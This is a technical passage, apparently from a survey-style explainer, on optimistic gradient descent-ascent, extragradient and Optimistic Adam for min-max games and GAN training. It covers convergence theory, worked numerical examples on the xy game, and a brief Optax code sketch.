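| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 1 | (0.900, 1.100) | 1.421 | 1.421 |
| 2 | (0.780, 1.180) | 1.414 | 1.428 |
| 3 | (0.654, 1.246) | 1.407 | 1.435 |
| 10 | (−0.298, 1.325) | 1.358 | 1.486 |
| 100 | (−0.122, −0.851) | 0.860 | 2.326 |
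| 1,000 | (0.005, 0.007) | 0.009 | 205 |

The optimistic pair still circles the equilibrium, about once every 62 steps, but it gets closer with each lap. Its distance from the equilibrium falls to about 0.6 of the starting value after 100 steps and about 0.006 after 1,000.

When η exceeds ½, the square root is imaginary and the larger squared size is 2η² + η√(4η² − 1), which reaches 1 at η = 1/√3 (about 0.577). For any larger η, the method fails to converge from some starting points. De Montbrun and Renault (2022) found the same limit in *Optimistic Gradient Descent Ascent in Zero-Sum and General-Sum Bilinear Games*, using a four-by-four matrix that carries the current and previous positions forward. In a general bilinear game x·Ay, the limit applies to η‖A‖.

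### Where the inward pull comes from

In complex form, the correction is iη(w(t) − w(t−1)). The last step moved the pair w by roughly iηw, so the correction is roughly iη · iηw = −η²w. This points toward the solution and has a length of η² times the distance to it. The plain part of the step still increases that distance by a factor of about ½η². With η = 0.1, the correction reduces the distance by about 1% per step and the plain part increases it by about 0.5%, for a net reduction of about 0.5%.

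A small amount of curvature would have the same effect, because giving each player a curvature of μ = η in the xy game also adds a pull of −η²w.

The pull is proportional to η², so very small steps lose most of the benefit. Cutting the distance tenfold takes about 454 steps with η = 0.1 but about 46,000 with η = 0.01. People often lower the step size when training is unstable, but here a step ten times smaller makes training a hundred times slower. De Montbrun and Renault also warn against making η too small. In the xy game the best fixed value is ½, where the squared distance eventually halves with each step, apart from a factor that grows much more slowly.

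The two-to-one ratio between the new and old gradients is not essential. The Optax tutorial gives a more general rule with two settings, α and β:

z(t+1) = z(t) − (α + β)ηF(z(t)) + βηF(z(t−1)).

Plain descent has α = 1 and β = 0, while the standard optimistic update has both equal to 1. If α = 1, the pull in the xy game is about βη² and the drift is still ½η², so for small steps β must be above about ½ for the method to converge. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) gives exact convergence conditions with the same threshold. A larger β can be much faster. With η = 0.1, cutting the distance tenfold takes about 56 steps at β = 5, compared with 454 at β = 1. But a large β also magnifies random errors in the difference between two gradients.

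Optimistic steps also work when the players take turns. Zhang and Yu proved that in bilinear games, alternating optimistic updates converge at every setting where simultaneous ones do, and at some others. Under their conditions, alternating raises the limit on η in the xy game from 0.577 to 0.667. It also removes the outward drift, so for small η the distance to the equilibrium shrinks about twice as fast.

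### Extragradient and the implicit step

The optimistic update closely follows a method that is stable but usually impractical. That method uses the gradient at the point where the step will end:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t+1)).

This step is implicit because the new position appears on both sides of the equation. Optimisation researchers call it the proximal point method. It is equivalent to solving the original game with an added penalty on each player for moving away from its current position. In the xy game, the step divides w by 1 − iη, so it multiplies the squared distance by 1/(1 + η²) and converges for any η. But with neural networks, every step would require solving a large system of equations.

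Extragradient replaces the unknown endpoint with a trial point. It takes a plain step to z′ = z(t) − ηF(z(t)), measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original position:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z′).

In the xy game this multiplies w by 1 + iη − η², which has squared size 1 − η² + η⁴.

The optimistic update estimates the future gradient without a trial step. It assumes that the gradient will change by as much in the next step as it did in the last one:

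F(z(t+1)) ≈ F(z(t)) + (F(z(t)) − F(z(t−1))).

Putting this estimate into the implicit step gives the optimistic rule.

Suppose η = 0.1 and the pair has just moved from (1.1, 0.9) to (1, 1). A plain step then leads to (0.9, 1.1), which is farther from the solution. Extragradient and the optimistic update both lead to (0.89, 1.09), and the implicit step leads to about (0.891, 1.089). Both points are closer to the solution than (1, 1).

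Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, explain why the results are so close. They showed that for smooth functions, both methods match the implicit step up to an error that shrinks faster than η². The xy game makes this visible, because the implicit factor expands to

1/(1 − iη) = 1 + iη − η² − iη³ + …

A plain step keeps only the terms 1 + iη. Extragradient also keeps −η², which pulls the iterates inward, and the larger optimistic factor has the same first three terms. Mokhtari and colleagues' result also covers nonconvex functions, but there it shows only that the steps are similar to the implicit step, which may not itself lead to a good solution.

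The following table gives the factor by which each method multiplies the squared distance in the xy game. For the optimistic update, this is the long-run factor.

| | Plain | Extragradient | Implicit | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1 + η² | 1 − η² + η⁴ | 1/(1 + η²) | ½(1 + √(1 − 4η²)) for η ≤ ½ |
| η = 0.1 | 1.010 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| η = 0.3 | 1.090 | 0.918 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
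| η = 0.5 | 1.250 | 0.813 | 0.800 | 0.500 |
| η = 0.6 | 1.360 | 0.770 | 0.735 | 1.118 |
| η = 1 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 3.732 |
| Gradients per step | 1 | 2 | Must solve an equation | 1 |

At small step sizes, the two methods differ mainly in how many times they evaluate the joint gradient. With η = 0.1, extragradient takes about 463 steps to cut the distance to the equilibrium tenfold, which requires 926 evaluations. The optimistic update takes about 454 steps, with one evaluation per step. When each method uses its best step size for this game, extragradient requires about 32 evaluations and the optimistic update about 14. However, extragradient works over a wider range of step sizes. It converges for any η below 1, and does so quickly at η = 0.6, where the optimistic update diverges.

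Mokhtari and colleagues describe the implicit method as the fastest in their plot of the xy game, but in the table the optimistic update is slightly faster for η up to 0.5. The start of the run can explain this difference. With η = 0.1, beginning with a plain step leaves the optimistic pair about 1% farther from the origin than the implicit method, and it takes about 100 steps to catch up.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, reached the optimistic update by making extragradient cheaper. Their version takes the trial step with the gradient saved from the previous trial point, so it has to compute only one new gradient:

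z′(t) = z(t) − ηF(z′(t−1))

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z′(t)).

The two-line version is called extrapolation from the past. Substituting one line into the other shows that its trial points z′ follow the optimistic rule exactly when the weights have no limits. When they do, as in a Wasserstein GAN with clipping, the two-line version applies the limits to both the trial point and the final point, which generally gives a different path from clipping after each optimistic step.

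### A method with several origins

The method is much older than GANs. Zhang and Yu credit the optimistic rule to Popov in 1980 and extragradient to Korpelevich in 1976. According to the 2018 paper by Gidel and colleagues, Korpelevich credited Polyak with a 1963 proposal to use extrapolated "prices" for stability. Mokhtari and colleagues trace the proximal point method to Martinet in 1970 and Rockafellar in 1976.

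Online learning researchers found the same update while working on a different problem. Chiang and co-authors published the two-line form in 2012, and Rakhlin and Sridharan extended it to arbitrary guesses. Their framework also includes Mirror Prox, a generalisation of extragradient. In unconstrained games, the framework gives extragradient if the guess is the gradient at the starting point of each step, and the optimistic update if the guess is the gradient from the previous trial point. Daskalakis and colleagues brought the method to GANs in 2017. Because of this history, papers on optimistic mirror descent, OGDA and extrapolation from the past often describe the same algorithm.

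### How the correction differs from momentum

Some sources call the optimistic correction a form of negative momentum, including the Optax tutorial and Mokhtari and colleagues. The two are related but not the same. Momentum adds a multiple β of the last move:

z(t+1) = z(t) − ηF(z(t)) + β(z(t) − z(t−1)).

If the last move were a plain gradient step, −ηF(z(t−1)), the +ηF(z(t−1)) term in the optimistic rule would exactly undo it, as momentum with β = −1 does. But momentum depends on every past gradient, because each move includes a multiple of the move before it, while the optimistic update uses only the current and previous gradients. The table shows the weight each method gives to current and past gradients, in multiples of η.

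| Method | Current | 1 step old | 2 steps old | 3 steps old | Total over all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Momentum, β = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| Momentum, β = −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.67 |
| Optimistic | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the gradient is steady, positive momentum speeds up descent and negative momentum slows it down. The optimistic update moves at the same speed as plain gradient descent in this case, because its correction term depends only on the change in the gradient between steps.

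In the xy game with small simultaneous steps, momentum multiplies the squared distance by approximately

1 + η²(1 + β)/(1 − β)³.

This is above 1 for every β between −1 and 1. Gidel and colleagues proved divergence for values of β down to −1/16 in their 2019 paper on negative momentum. Zhang and Yu proved more generally that simultaneous updates with momentum never converge in bilinear games, even if the two players use different values of β.

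For alternating updates, Gidel and colleagues proved convergence with β = −½ for one player and no momentum for the other, and Zhang and Yu showed that at least one player's β must be negative. Gidel and colleagues' combination is slow at small step sizes, taking about 2,000 steps to cut the distance tenfold in the xy game with η = 0.1, compared with 454 for simultaneous optimistic updates. But it also allows η up to about 1.41, so comparing them at one small step size overstates its disadvantage. Zhang (2020) proved in *On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization* that when both players' objectives have curvature, negative momentum speeds up convergence near the solution, though not to the best possible rate.

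Gidel and colleagues also tried negative momentum on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, using alternating updates and the original logarithmic loss. They kept the generator's momentum at 0.5 and varied only the discriminator's. Negative values generally gave better images. They suggest that negative momentum slows the discriminator's learning, which gives the generator more useful gradients, an effect that the xy game does not capture.

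## What is proved about where the optimistic method ends up

In the xy game, solving one quadratic equation shows where the optimistic method ends up. Other games need general theorems, whose guarantees get weaker as they assume less about f. For bilinear games, they guarantee fast convergence to an exact solution. For games between deep networks, no theorem rules out ending at a point that is not a solution, or cycling forever. Random gradients add a further problem, even in bilinear games.

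### Bilinear games

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that in a game x·Ay with small η, the last iterate ends up close to a solution. They scale A so that ‖A‖ is at most 1, and they require η < 1/(3γ²), where 1/γ is the square of the smallest nonzero amount by which A stretches a vector. Let Δ(t) be the squared distance from the solutions, with each direction weighted by how strongly A acts on it. After the first few steps,

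Δ(t) ≤ (1 − η²/γ²)Δ(t−1) + 16η³Δ(0).

The first term shrinks the distance and the second adds a fixed amount back. They balance at Δ = 16ηγ²Δ(0), so the theorem only guarantees that the pair gets within 4γ√η times its starting distance.

In the xy game γ = 1, and with η = 0.1 this radius is 1.26 times the starting distance, so the theorem guarantees no progress. To guarantee that the method gets within 1% of the starting distance, the theorem would need a step size of about 0.000006 and hundreds of billions of steps. With η = 0.1 the method actually gets that close within 1,000 steps, so the leftover distance comes from the proof, not the method.

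Liang and Stokes (2018), in *Interaction Matters*, removed the leftover for square matrices of full rank. With η = 1/(2√2‖A‖), the pair comes within ε of the solution after at most about

16κ log(4√2 r/ε) steps,

where r bounds the starting distance and κ is the squared ratio of A's largest stretch to its smallest. This is linear convergence, meaning that the distance shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per step in the long run. The earlier theorem needed a number of steps of order ε⁻⁴ log(1/ε). For a tenfold reduction in the xy game, Liang and Stokes' bound gives 65 steps, and the exact long-run figure is 29.

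The factor κ can matter more than ε. In the game x₁y₁ + 0.1x₂y₂, κ is 100. At the same step size, the first pair of variables still takes 29 steps for a tenfold reduction, but the second takes about 3,700. A matrix with one very weak direction can therefore make training look stuck even though it is converging.

Mokhtari and colleagues obtained the same dependence on κ by treating the optimistic update as an implicit step with a small error. Their proof also covers games where both players' objectives have curvature of at least μ. With η = 1/(4L), where L bounds how fast the gradients can change, the number of steps grows in proportion to L/μ. For the earlier game with μ = 1 and b = 10, this step size cuts the distance tenfold in about 37 steps, while plain simultaneous steps need 463 at their best setting. The theorem's step size is cautious, since η = 0.05 needs only about 7 steps.

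### Monotone games

Some monotone games are neither bilinear nor strongly curved. The standard theorems add one assumption, that F is L-Lipschitz, meaning that the joint gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. The average of the optimistic iterates then approaches a solution at a rate of 1/T, measured by a version of the duality gap, while the last iterate approaches at the slower rate of 1/√T.

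Golowich and co-authors proved the slower rate in 2020 for unconstrained games, under an extra assumption about second derivatives. They also showed that no method in a broad family that includes extragradient can beat this rate on every bilinear game, according to *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm* (Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng, 2022).

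This is consistent with linear convergence, as the game f(x, y) = s·xy shows. After T optimistic steps of small size η, the distance from the solution falls to about e^(−η²s²T/2) of its starting value, which is linear convergence for any fixed s. The gradient's length is s times the distance. For a given T, this length is largest when s = 1/(η√T), where it is about 0.61/(η√T) times the starting distance. So for every T, there is a value of s for which the gradient is still of order 1/√T after T steps.

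Gorbunov, Taylor and Gidel (2022), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Gradient Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, dropped the assumption about second derivatives and gave explicit constants. If D is the starting distance from a solution and η = 1/(3L), then after N steps of the two-line version

‖F(z(N))‖² ≤ 123L²D²/(N + 32).

This bound guarantees that the gradient falls to 0.01·LD within about 1.2 million steps, but in the xy game about 68 steps are enough with the same step size. The bound has to hold for the worst monotone game, so it is a poor estimate of how many steps any particular game needs.

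Constraints make the proof harder. When a player is at the edge of the allowed set, the gradient may never reach zero, and other common measures of progress can rise from one step to the next even in bilinear games. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng instead measured the part of the gradient that the boundary does not block. This quantity plus a small correction, which they found by computer search, never increases under optimistic steps. They used this to prove the 1/√T rate for any convex constraints and a constant step size, and Gorbunov and colleagues proved it independently.

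Anchored versions of extragradient are faster, reducing the gradient at a rate of 1/T. They add a pull towards the starting point that fades over time. Gorbunov and colleagues warn that this pull can be harmful outside monotone games. Their example is a network with three weights in a row and the loss (y − w₃w₂w₁x)², which is flat to second order at w = (0, 0, 0). The anchored method converges to this bad point if it starts close enough and takes small steps. Extragradient and the optimistic method escape it from almost every starting point.

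### Players who choose probabilities

In games such as Matching Pennies, each player chooses a probability for every action. Optimistic multiplicative weights is the natural version of the method here. It gives action i a probability proportional to

exp(η × (total past payoff of i + latest payoff of i)),

so the latest payoff counts twice. With d actions, the average iterate approaches equilibrium at a rate of (log d)/T, which is fast even when d is very large.

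The last iterate also converges, but no general rate holds. Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, cite a 2024 proof that convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For any number of steps, there is a game in which the players are still a fixed distance from equilibrium after that many steps. According to the 2024 paper's title, fast convergence "Requires Forgetful Algorithms", and multiplicative weights is not forgetful because it sums all past payoffs with equal weight. If the equilibrium is unique, convergence is eventually linear, but its speed depends on the game.

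Cai, Luo and colleagues get around the problem by making the average iterate the one that the players actually use. Each player runs optimistic multiplicative weights privately, but plays the average of all its private choices so far. The private method still needs the payoffs that the private choices would have received. If ū(t) is the payoff vector observed at step t, and u(1), u(2), … are those for the private choices, then

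u(t) = t·ū(t) − (u(1) + … + u(t−1)).

Suppose an opponent in Matching Pennies privately chooses heads with probability 0.8 and then 0.4, but plays 0.8 and then the average of the two, 0.6. A player who wins when the coins match observes payoffs for heads of 0.6 and then 0.2. The formula gives 2 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is the payoff of heads against the private choice of 0.4.

The last iterate now converges at the same (log d)/T rate as the average, and this holds at every step, not only at a final step fixed in advance. But the formula works only if payoffs are linear in the opponents' choices and all players use the same scheme. It therefore applies to matrix games, including some models of language-model training on preferences, but not to networks whose weights affect the payoffs nonlinearly.

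### Beyond monotone games

Mertikopoulos and colleagues replaced monotonicity with a weaker condition called coherence. In a coherent game, the saddle points are exactly the points z* for which

F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0 for every z,

so a plain step never heads away from a solution to first order. The condition compares each point only with the solutions, while monotonicity compares every pair of points. If the inequality is strict everywhere except at solutions, the game is strictly coherent. In the xy game the left side is always zero.

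Their "optimistic mirror descent" is extragradient, with its two gradients per step. Without constraints, a few lines of algebra show why coherence helps. If z′ is the trial point and z⁺ the new position, then

‖z⁺ − z*‖² ≤ ‖z − z*‖² − 2ηF(z′)·(z′ − z*) − η²(1 − η²L²)‖F(z)‖².

Coherence makes the middle term zero or negative, so if η < 1/L, each step reduces the distance until the gradient is zero. The one-gradient optimistic update does not guarantee a reduction at every step. In the xy run, its first step increased the distance.

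Mertikopoulos and colleagues conclude that the last iterate converges to a solution in every coherent game, but the theorem needs a further condition, that the gradient is zero only at solutions. Take

f(x, y) = x⁴/4 − 2x³/3 + x²/2 − y²/2, with x between −1 and 2.

The game's only saddle point is (0, 0), and F(z)·z = x²(x − 1)² + y², so the game is coherent. But the gradient is also zero at (1, 0), and with small steps every run that starts with x above 1 converges to that point. Strict coherence rules out such points. Even under strict coherence, the theorem gives no convergence rate, and coherence is hard to check for a pair of networks.

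Other work assumes that f is concave in y but allows any smooth shape in x. The goal is then to find a point where the gradient of Φ(x) = max over y of f(x, y) has length at most ε. Mahdavinia, Deng and colleagues, in *Tight Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods For Nonconvex Minimax Problems*, found that optimism does not improve the rate here. If f is strongly concave in y, both the plain and optimistic methods need on the order of κ²/ε² gradients, where κ is now the ratio of f's smoothness constant to its minimum curvature in y. Without strong concavity, both need on the order of ε⁻⁶. They also proved that the optimistic method cannot improve on these rates with the step sizes they chose.

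Those step sizes probably explain the tie. When f is strongly concave in y, x moves about κ² times more slowly than y. The y player therefore stays near its best reply, and the x player's problem is close to ordinary minimisation, with little rotation for the optimistic method to correct.

### Settling at a point that is not a solution

When neither player's objective has a helpful shape, theorems can still describe which resting points attract nearby runs. Daskalakis and Panageas call a point stable if small disturbances do not grow there, to first order, for all small enough step sizes. They proved two results for smooth games:

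- Every local min-max point is stable under plain updates, unless the motion near it includes a direction of pure rotation. The xy game is such an exception.
- Every point that is stable under plain updates is also stable under optimistic ones, if η < 1/(2L).

Both methods also avoid unstable points from almost every start, with an extra condition in the optimistic case. But optimism adds stable points, and some of these are not solutions. One of their examples is

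f(x, y) = x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy.

At (0, 0), the y player, who is trying to maximise f, is at the worst possible place, because f(0, y) = y²/2 and moving either way would increase f. The x player's curvature pulls the pair inwards exactly as strongly as y's curvature pushes it outwards, which leaves pure rotation, with eigenvalues ±i√15. Plain gradient steps spiral away from this point. The optimistic correction pulls towards the centre of any rotation, whether or not the centre is a solution, so with η = 0.1 the pair gets about 10% closer to (0, 0) at each step.

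Plain updates can also settle at false solutions. In f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy, the point (0, 0) is not a saddle point, because the x player could lower f by moving in either direction while y stays still. But y soon moves to its best reply, 0.6x, which turns f into 0.055x², and x then lowers f by moving back toward 0. The point would be a reasonable answer if y always moved second. Whether such a point counts as a failure depends on what the two trained networks are for.

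Daskalakis and Panageas compared the two methods by combining both examples into one polynomial, which also has a true local solution, and running each method from 10,000 random starting points.

| Where the runs ended | Plain | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| True local solution | 78% | 35.4% |
| Non-solution stable under both methods | 19% | 29% |
| Non-solution stable only under optimistic updates | 0% | 25.8% |
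| Did not converge | 3% | 9.8% |

More than half of the optimistic runs settled at a non-solution. In a second test, with ten variables and a planted solution, the optimistic method reached the solution from 87% of starts, compared with 79.3% for the other method. So neither method is better at finding solutions in general. When a pair of networks stops moving, a separate check, such as the duality gap, is needed to tell whether they have reached a solution.

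Networks also create resting points that are not equilibria. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, studied games in which each player's weights pass through a smooth function before entering a bilinear game. Wherever that function is flat, the player's gradient is zero, even if its output is far from the equilibrium. Plain updates can end at such points from a set of starting points with positive volume, and they cycle from others. The analysis does not cover optimistic updates, but they have the same resting points.

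### Cycles and hardness

Optimistic updates can also circle forever, even with exact gradients and a local solution nearby. Consider

f(x, y) = xy + φ(x) − φ(y), with φ(z) = z²/20 − z⁴/24 + z⁶/150.

The point (0, 0) is a local saddle point, and the gradient is zero nowhere else. Let s = x² + y². In continuous time, s averaged over a lap changes at a rate of about

−0.05 s(s − 1)(s − 4).

Runs that start within distance 1 of the solution spiral into it. All others approach a cycle at distance 2, which contains no solution or other stationary point. The optimistic correction adds −ηs to the rate at which s, the squared distance from the solution, changes. With η = 0.01, the cycle moves in only to about 1.98, and only runs that start within about 1.03 reach the solution. The cycle disappears when η exceeds about 0.11, so reducing the step size could be the wrong response to a loss that keeps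 swinging. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher showed in 2021 that many min-max methods, including extragradient, can be drawn to cycles of this kind.

No simple change to the update can remove the difficulty in general. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that approximate local solutions exist in smooth games with linear constraints linking the players' choices, but that any method using only function values and gradients needs exponentially many evaluations to find one in the worst case. Games between real networks may be easier than this worst case.

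### Random gradients

Practical training estimates each gradient from a random batch of data. In the xy game, suppose every gradient has an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Since each optimistic step cancels half of the previous step's error, the lasting disturbance is ησ per player. Over one step, the errors add about 2η²σ² to the mean squared distance from the solution, while the optimistic pull removes a fraction η² of it. The two balance when

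mean squared distance ≈ 2σ².

The step size cancels out because smaller steps reduce the noise and weaken the pull by the same factor. The pair therefore keeps wandering at a typical distance of about 1.4σ, however small η is.

If both players have curvature μ, the inward pull gains a term of 2ημ, and the balance becomes about 2ησ²/(2μ + η). Smaller steps now help, as the typical (root-mean-square) distances for σ = 1 show:

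| η | No curvature | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.46 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.31 |
| 0.001 | 1.41 | 0.10 |

In their main theorem on noisy gradients, Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved that extragradient converges with probability 1 if the game is strictly coherent and the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum, as with steps of 1/t. Strict coherence excludes the xy game. In that game, the pull toward the equilibrium is proportional to η², the square of the step size, so such a schedule provides only a finite total pull, and the effect of the starting point never disappears.

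Larger batches reduce the error even in games without curvature. The error from a batch of B examples is proportional to 1/√B, so a batch four times as large halves the distance to the equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues ran optimistic updates with batches of 50 and 200 in the game where a generator learns a mean, and found them stable as long as the batch was of reasonable size. In their two-dimensional example, the balance above gives a typical generator error of about 0.2 for batches of 50 and 0.1 for batches of 200. A fixed batch size leaves a fixed error, so exact convergence requires batches that keep growing. Mahdavinia and colleagues' theorem for strongly concave games likewise uses batches of at least σ²/ε² examples, or 10,000 for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

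Variance reduction has a similar effect when the dataset is fixed. The method occasionally computes the full gradient at a saved copy of the weights. It uses each later batch only to estimate how much the gradient has changed since that copy, and the error in this estimate shrinks to zero as the weights converge. Mokhtari and colleagues mention a version for extragradient by Chavdarova and co-authors, but that version's guarantee requires curvature for both players.

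Another remedy is to add the missing curvature artificially. Cai, Luo and colleagues report that methods that perturb a zero-sum game in a similar way have last-iterate guarantees under noise. The rate was roughly T^(−1/10) in 2024 and improved to T^(−1/7) in 2025. Even at the newer rate, reducing the guaranteed error tenfold takes ten million times as many steps.

Unequal steps can bring the optimistic method closer to the solution when gradients are noisy. In the general rule with settings α and β, the pull toward the solution in the xy game is about αβη², while the lasting noise depends only on αη. Reducing α alone therefore weakens the noise more than the pull. With η = 0.1 and β = 1, the typical distance to the solution falls from 1.46σ to 0.36σ when α is lowered from 1 to 0.1. Convergence becomes about five times slower, but getting the same accuracy from larger batches would take about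 16 times as much data per step. To remove the error entirely, α and β must both shrink over time, α faster than β, but slowly enough that the pull summed over all steps grows without limit.

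## Training a generator and a discriminator with optimistic updates

### The loss and the number of discriminator steps

The theorems about optimistic updates cover min-max games, so the loss should be a single number that the generator lowers and the discriminator raises. Daskalakis and colleagues used the Wasserstein loss with a gradient penalty. A stronger choice today is the relativistic pairing loss, which Huang and colleagues used for R3GAN, their simplified modern GAN. It compares each fake with a real image:

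min over G, max over D of E[f(D(fake) − D(real))], with f(u) = −log(1 + e^(−u)).

Here a high score means "fake". Under the original loss, one boundary can separate all the real images from all the fakes, and the generator does well by moving every sample just past it, even if the samples are all alike. Comparing pairs keeps a boundary near each real image. On stacked digit images with 1,000 possible combinations, a GAN with the relativistic loss produced all 1,000, while one with the original loss produced 693. Both had two zero-centred penalties on the discriminator,

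R₁ = (γ/2) E‖∇D(real)‖² and R₂ = (γ/2) E‖∇D(fake)‖²,

where ∇D is the slope of the score with respect to the pixels.

With optimistic updates, one discriminator step per generator step is a better starting point than several. If the discriminator takes five steps, the error in using the generator's last gradient to predict its next one grows about fivefold, so the part of the regret bound that depends on the squared error grows about 25-fold. The discriminator also benefits less from optimism, because the generator doesn't change during those five steps. In a bilinear game, this makes the discriminator's optimistic correction zero on four of them.

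The xy game weakens this argument, because it shows no difference in speed. With alternating optimistic updates and η = 0.1, one generator step and five discriminator steps cut the squared distance from the solution by about 6%, and so do three rounds of one step each. Both schedules use six gradients. The case for equal steps therefore rests mostly on experiments, not all of which use optimistic updates. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, found that a related relativistic loss with a gradient penalty, trained with one discriminator step per generator step, gave better images than the penalised Wasserstein loss.

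### Putting the correction inside Adam

Most GAN training uses Adam, an optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Optimistic Adam applies the optimistic correction to Adam's step. For a weight θ with gradient g(t), it computes

m(t) = β₁m(t−1) + (1 − β₁)g(t)

v(t) = β₂v(t−1) + (1 − β₂)g(t)²

r(t) = m(t)/√(v(t) + ε)

θ(t) = θ(t−1) − 2ηr(t) + ηr(t−1).

The running average m acts as momentum, and dividing by √v makes the step depend on a gradient's size relative to its recent size. Before the division, the algorithm corrects m and v for having started at zero. The discriminator uses the same update with the sign of its gradient reversed.

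Momentum can cancel the optimistic correction. Daskalakis and colleagues used β₁ = 0.5 for images, which makes m(t) the mean of m(t−1) and g(t). It follows that

2m(t) − m(t−1) = g(t).

If v changes little between steps, the update reduces to −ηg(t)/√v, which is Adam without momentum or optimism. In the xy game, simultaneous steps of this kind spiral outward.

Optax has a more general version, `optimistic_adam_v2`, whose step is −η[αr(t) + β(r(t) − r(t−1))]. Setting α = β = 1 gives the rule above. In the xy game, with small simultaneous steps and a constant v, this converges only if

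β/α > ½ + β₁/(1 − β₁).

Nesterov momentum, which gives the newest gradient extra weight, lowers the threshold slightly:

| β₁ | Smallest β/α | Smallest β/α with Nesterov momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 8.6 |

The defaults in Optax are β₁ = 0.9 with Nesterov momentum and α = β = 1, well short of the 8.6 needed. The library's own demonstration on the xy game overrides them with a ratio of 100, and the distance falls from about 2.2 to 0.001 in 1,024 steps. A PyTorch version, nnpiv's *oadam.OAdam*, also defaults to β₁ = 0.9. The simplest remedy is to set β₁ to zero, as in this sketch of one simultaneous update:

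```python
def make_opt():
    return optax.optimistic_adam_v2(
        1e-4, alpha=1.0, beta=1.0, b1=0.0, b2=0.9)

opt_g, opt_d = make_opt(), make_opt()
state_g, state_d = opt_g.init(gen), opt_d.init(disc)

# Both gradients use the current pair.
grad_g, grad_d = jax.grad(loss, argnums=(0, 1))(gen, disc, batch)
grad_d = jax.tree.map(jnp.negative, grad_d)  # disc maximises

step_g, state_g = opt_g.update(grad_g, state_g, gen)
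step_d, state_d = opt_d.update(grad_d, state_d, disc)
gen = optax.apply_updates(gen, step_g)
disc = optax.apply_updates(disc, step_d)
```

Low momentum also helps ordinary Adam. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026) proved in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* that Adam diverges on bilinear games whatever its settings. In their analysis, the outward push near the solution is proportional to (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), where β₁ is Adam's momentum parameter, so it is 19 times as strong at β₁ = 0.9 as at zero. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, a larger β₁ usually helps. Their proofs assume exact gradients, but their GAN experiments with random batches agreed with the predictions.

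### Step size and batch size

For images, Daskalakis and colleagues used batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.0001 for both networks. *Adaptive and Universal Algorithms for Variational Inequalities with Optimal Convergence* (2020) describes tests of Optimistic Adam with two pairs of learning rates. The better pair was 0.00005 for the generator and 0.0005 for the discriminator, which makes the discriminator's rate ten times the generator's without requiring extra gradients.

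These learning rates are not directly comparable with η in the xy game, because Adam divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients. With exact gradients, v shrinks as the players approach a solution, so the effective step size grows and eventually becomes too large for convergence. Noise from random batches keeps v from vanishing, but it also keeps the generator and discriminator moving. Lowering the learning rate late in training counters the growth in step size. Reducing the noise may require larger batches, since smaller steps alone don't remove it in a game without curvature.

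### The original experiments

Daskalakis and colleagues tested optimistic updates on DNA sequences because they could compare the result with a known distribution. They generated 40,000 sequences of six nucleotides, with separate probabilities for the four letters at each position, and set aside 10% for validation. The true distribution has only 18 free parameters, three per position. They trained 50 Wasserstein GANs with small convolutional networks for each combination of optimiser and learning rate. They scored each model by the KL divergence between the generated and true distributions, which is zero when the two match.

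The researchers compared optimistic gradient descent with methods that included gradient descent with momentum, Nesterov momentum and Adagrad, an older method with adaptive step sizes. When they chose the learning rate and iteration with the lowest validation loss, optimistic gradient descent achieved a lower KL divergence than these methods. When they used the model from the last epoch, Optimistic Adam did best. By both criteria, optimistic gradient descent did better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. The paper presents these results as plots, without a table of values.

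The second experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and measured the inception score. This score is high when a pretrained classifier assigns each generated image confidently to a class and the images cover many classes. Optimistic Adam with one discriminator step beat Optimistic Adam with five. It also beat ordinary Adam with either one step, which did poorly, or five. The researchers then compared the two best methods, Optimistic Adam with one step and Adam with five, again in 35 runs of 30 epochs. As before, the paper gives the results as curves instead of numbers.

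All the CIFAR-10 runs used β₁ = 0.5, so the optimistic runs were close to Adam without momentum, though not identical, because β₂ = 0.9 lets v change noticeably between steps. No run used ordinary Adam with β₁ = 0, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from optimism and how much from removing momentum.

Later comparisons were mixed. Gidel and colleagues tuned several versions of Adam on CIFAR-10 and averaged the best inception scores over five runs. On a Wasserstein GAN with weight limits, Optimistic Adam scored 5.74 and Adam with simultaneous updates scored 6.05. On a residual network, Optimistic Adam did better, with 7.98 against 7.51. Extragradient inside Adam, combined with weight averaging, had the best score, 8.47.

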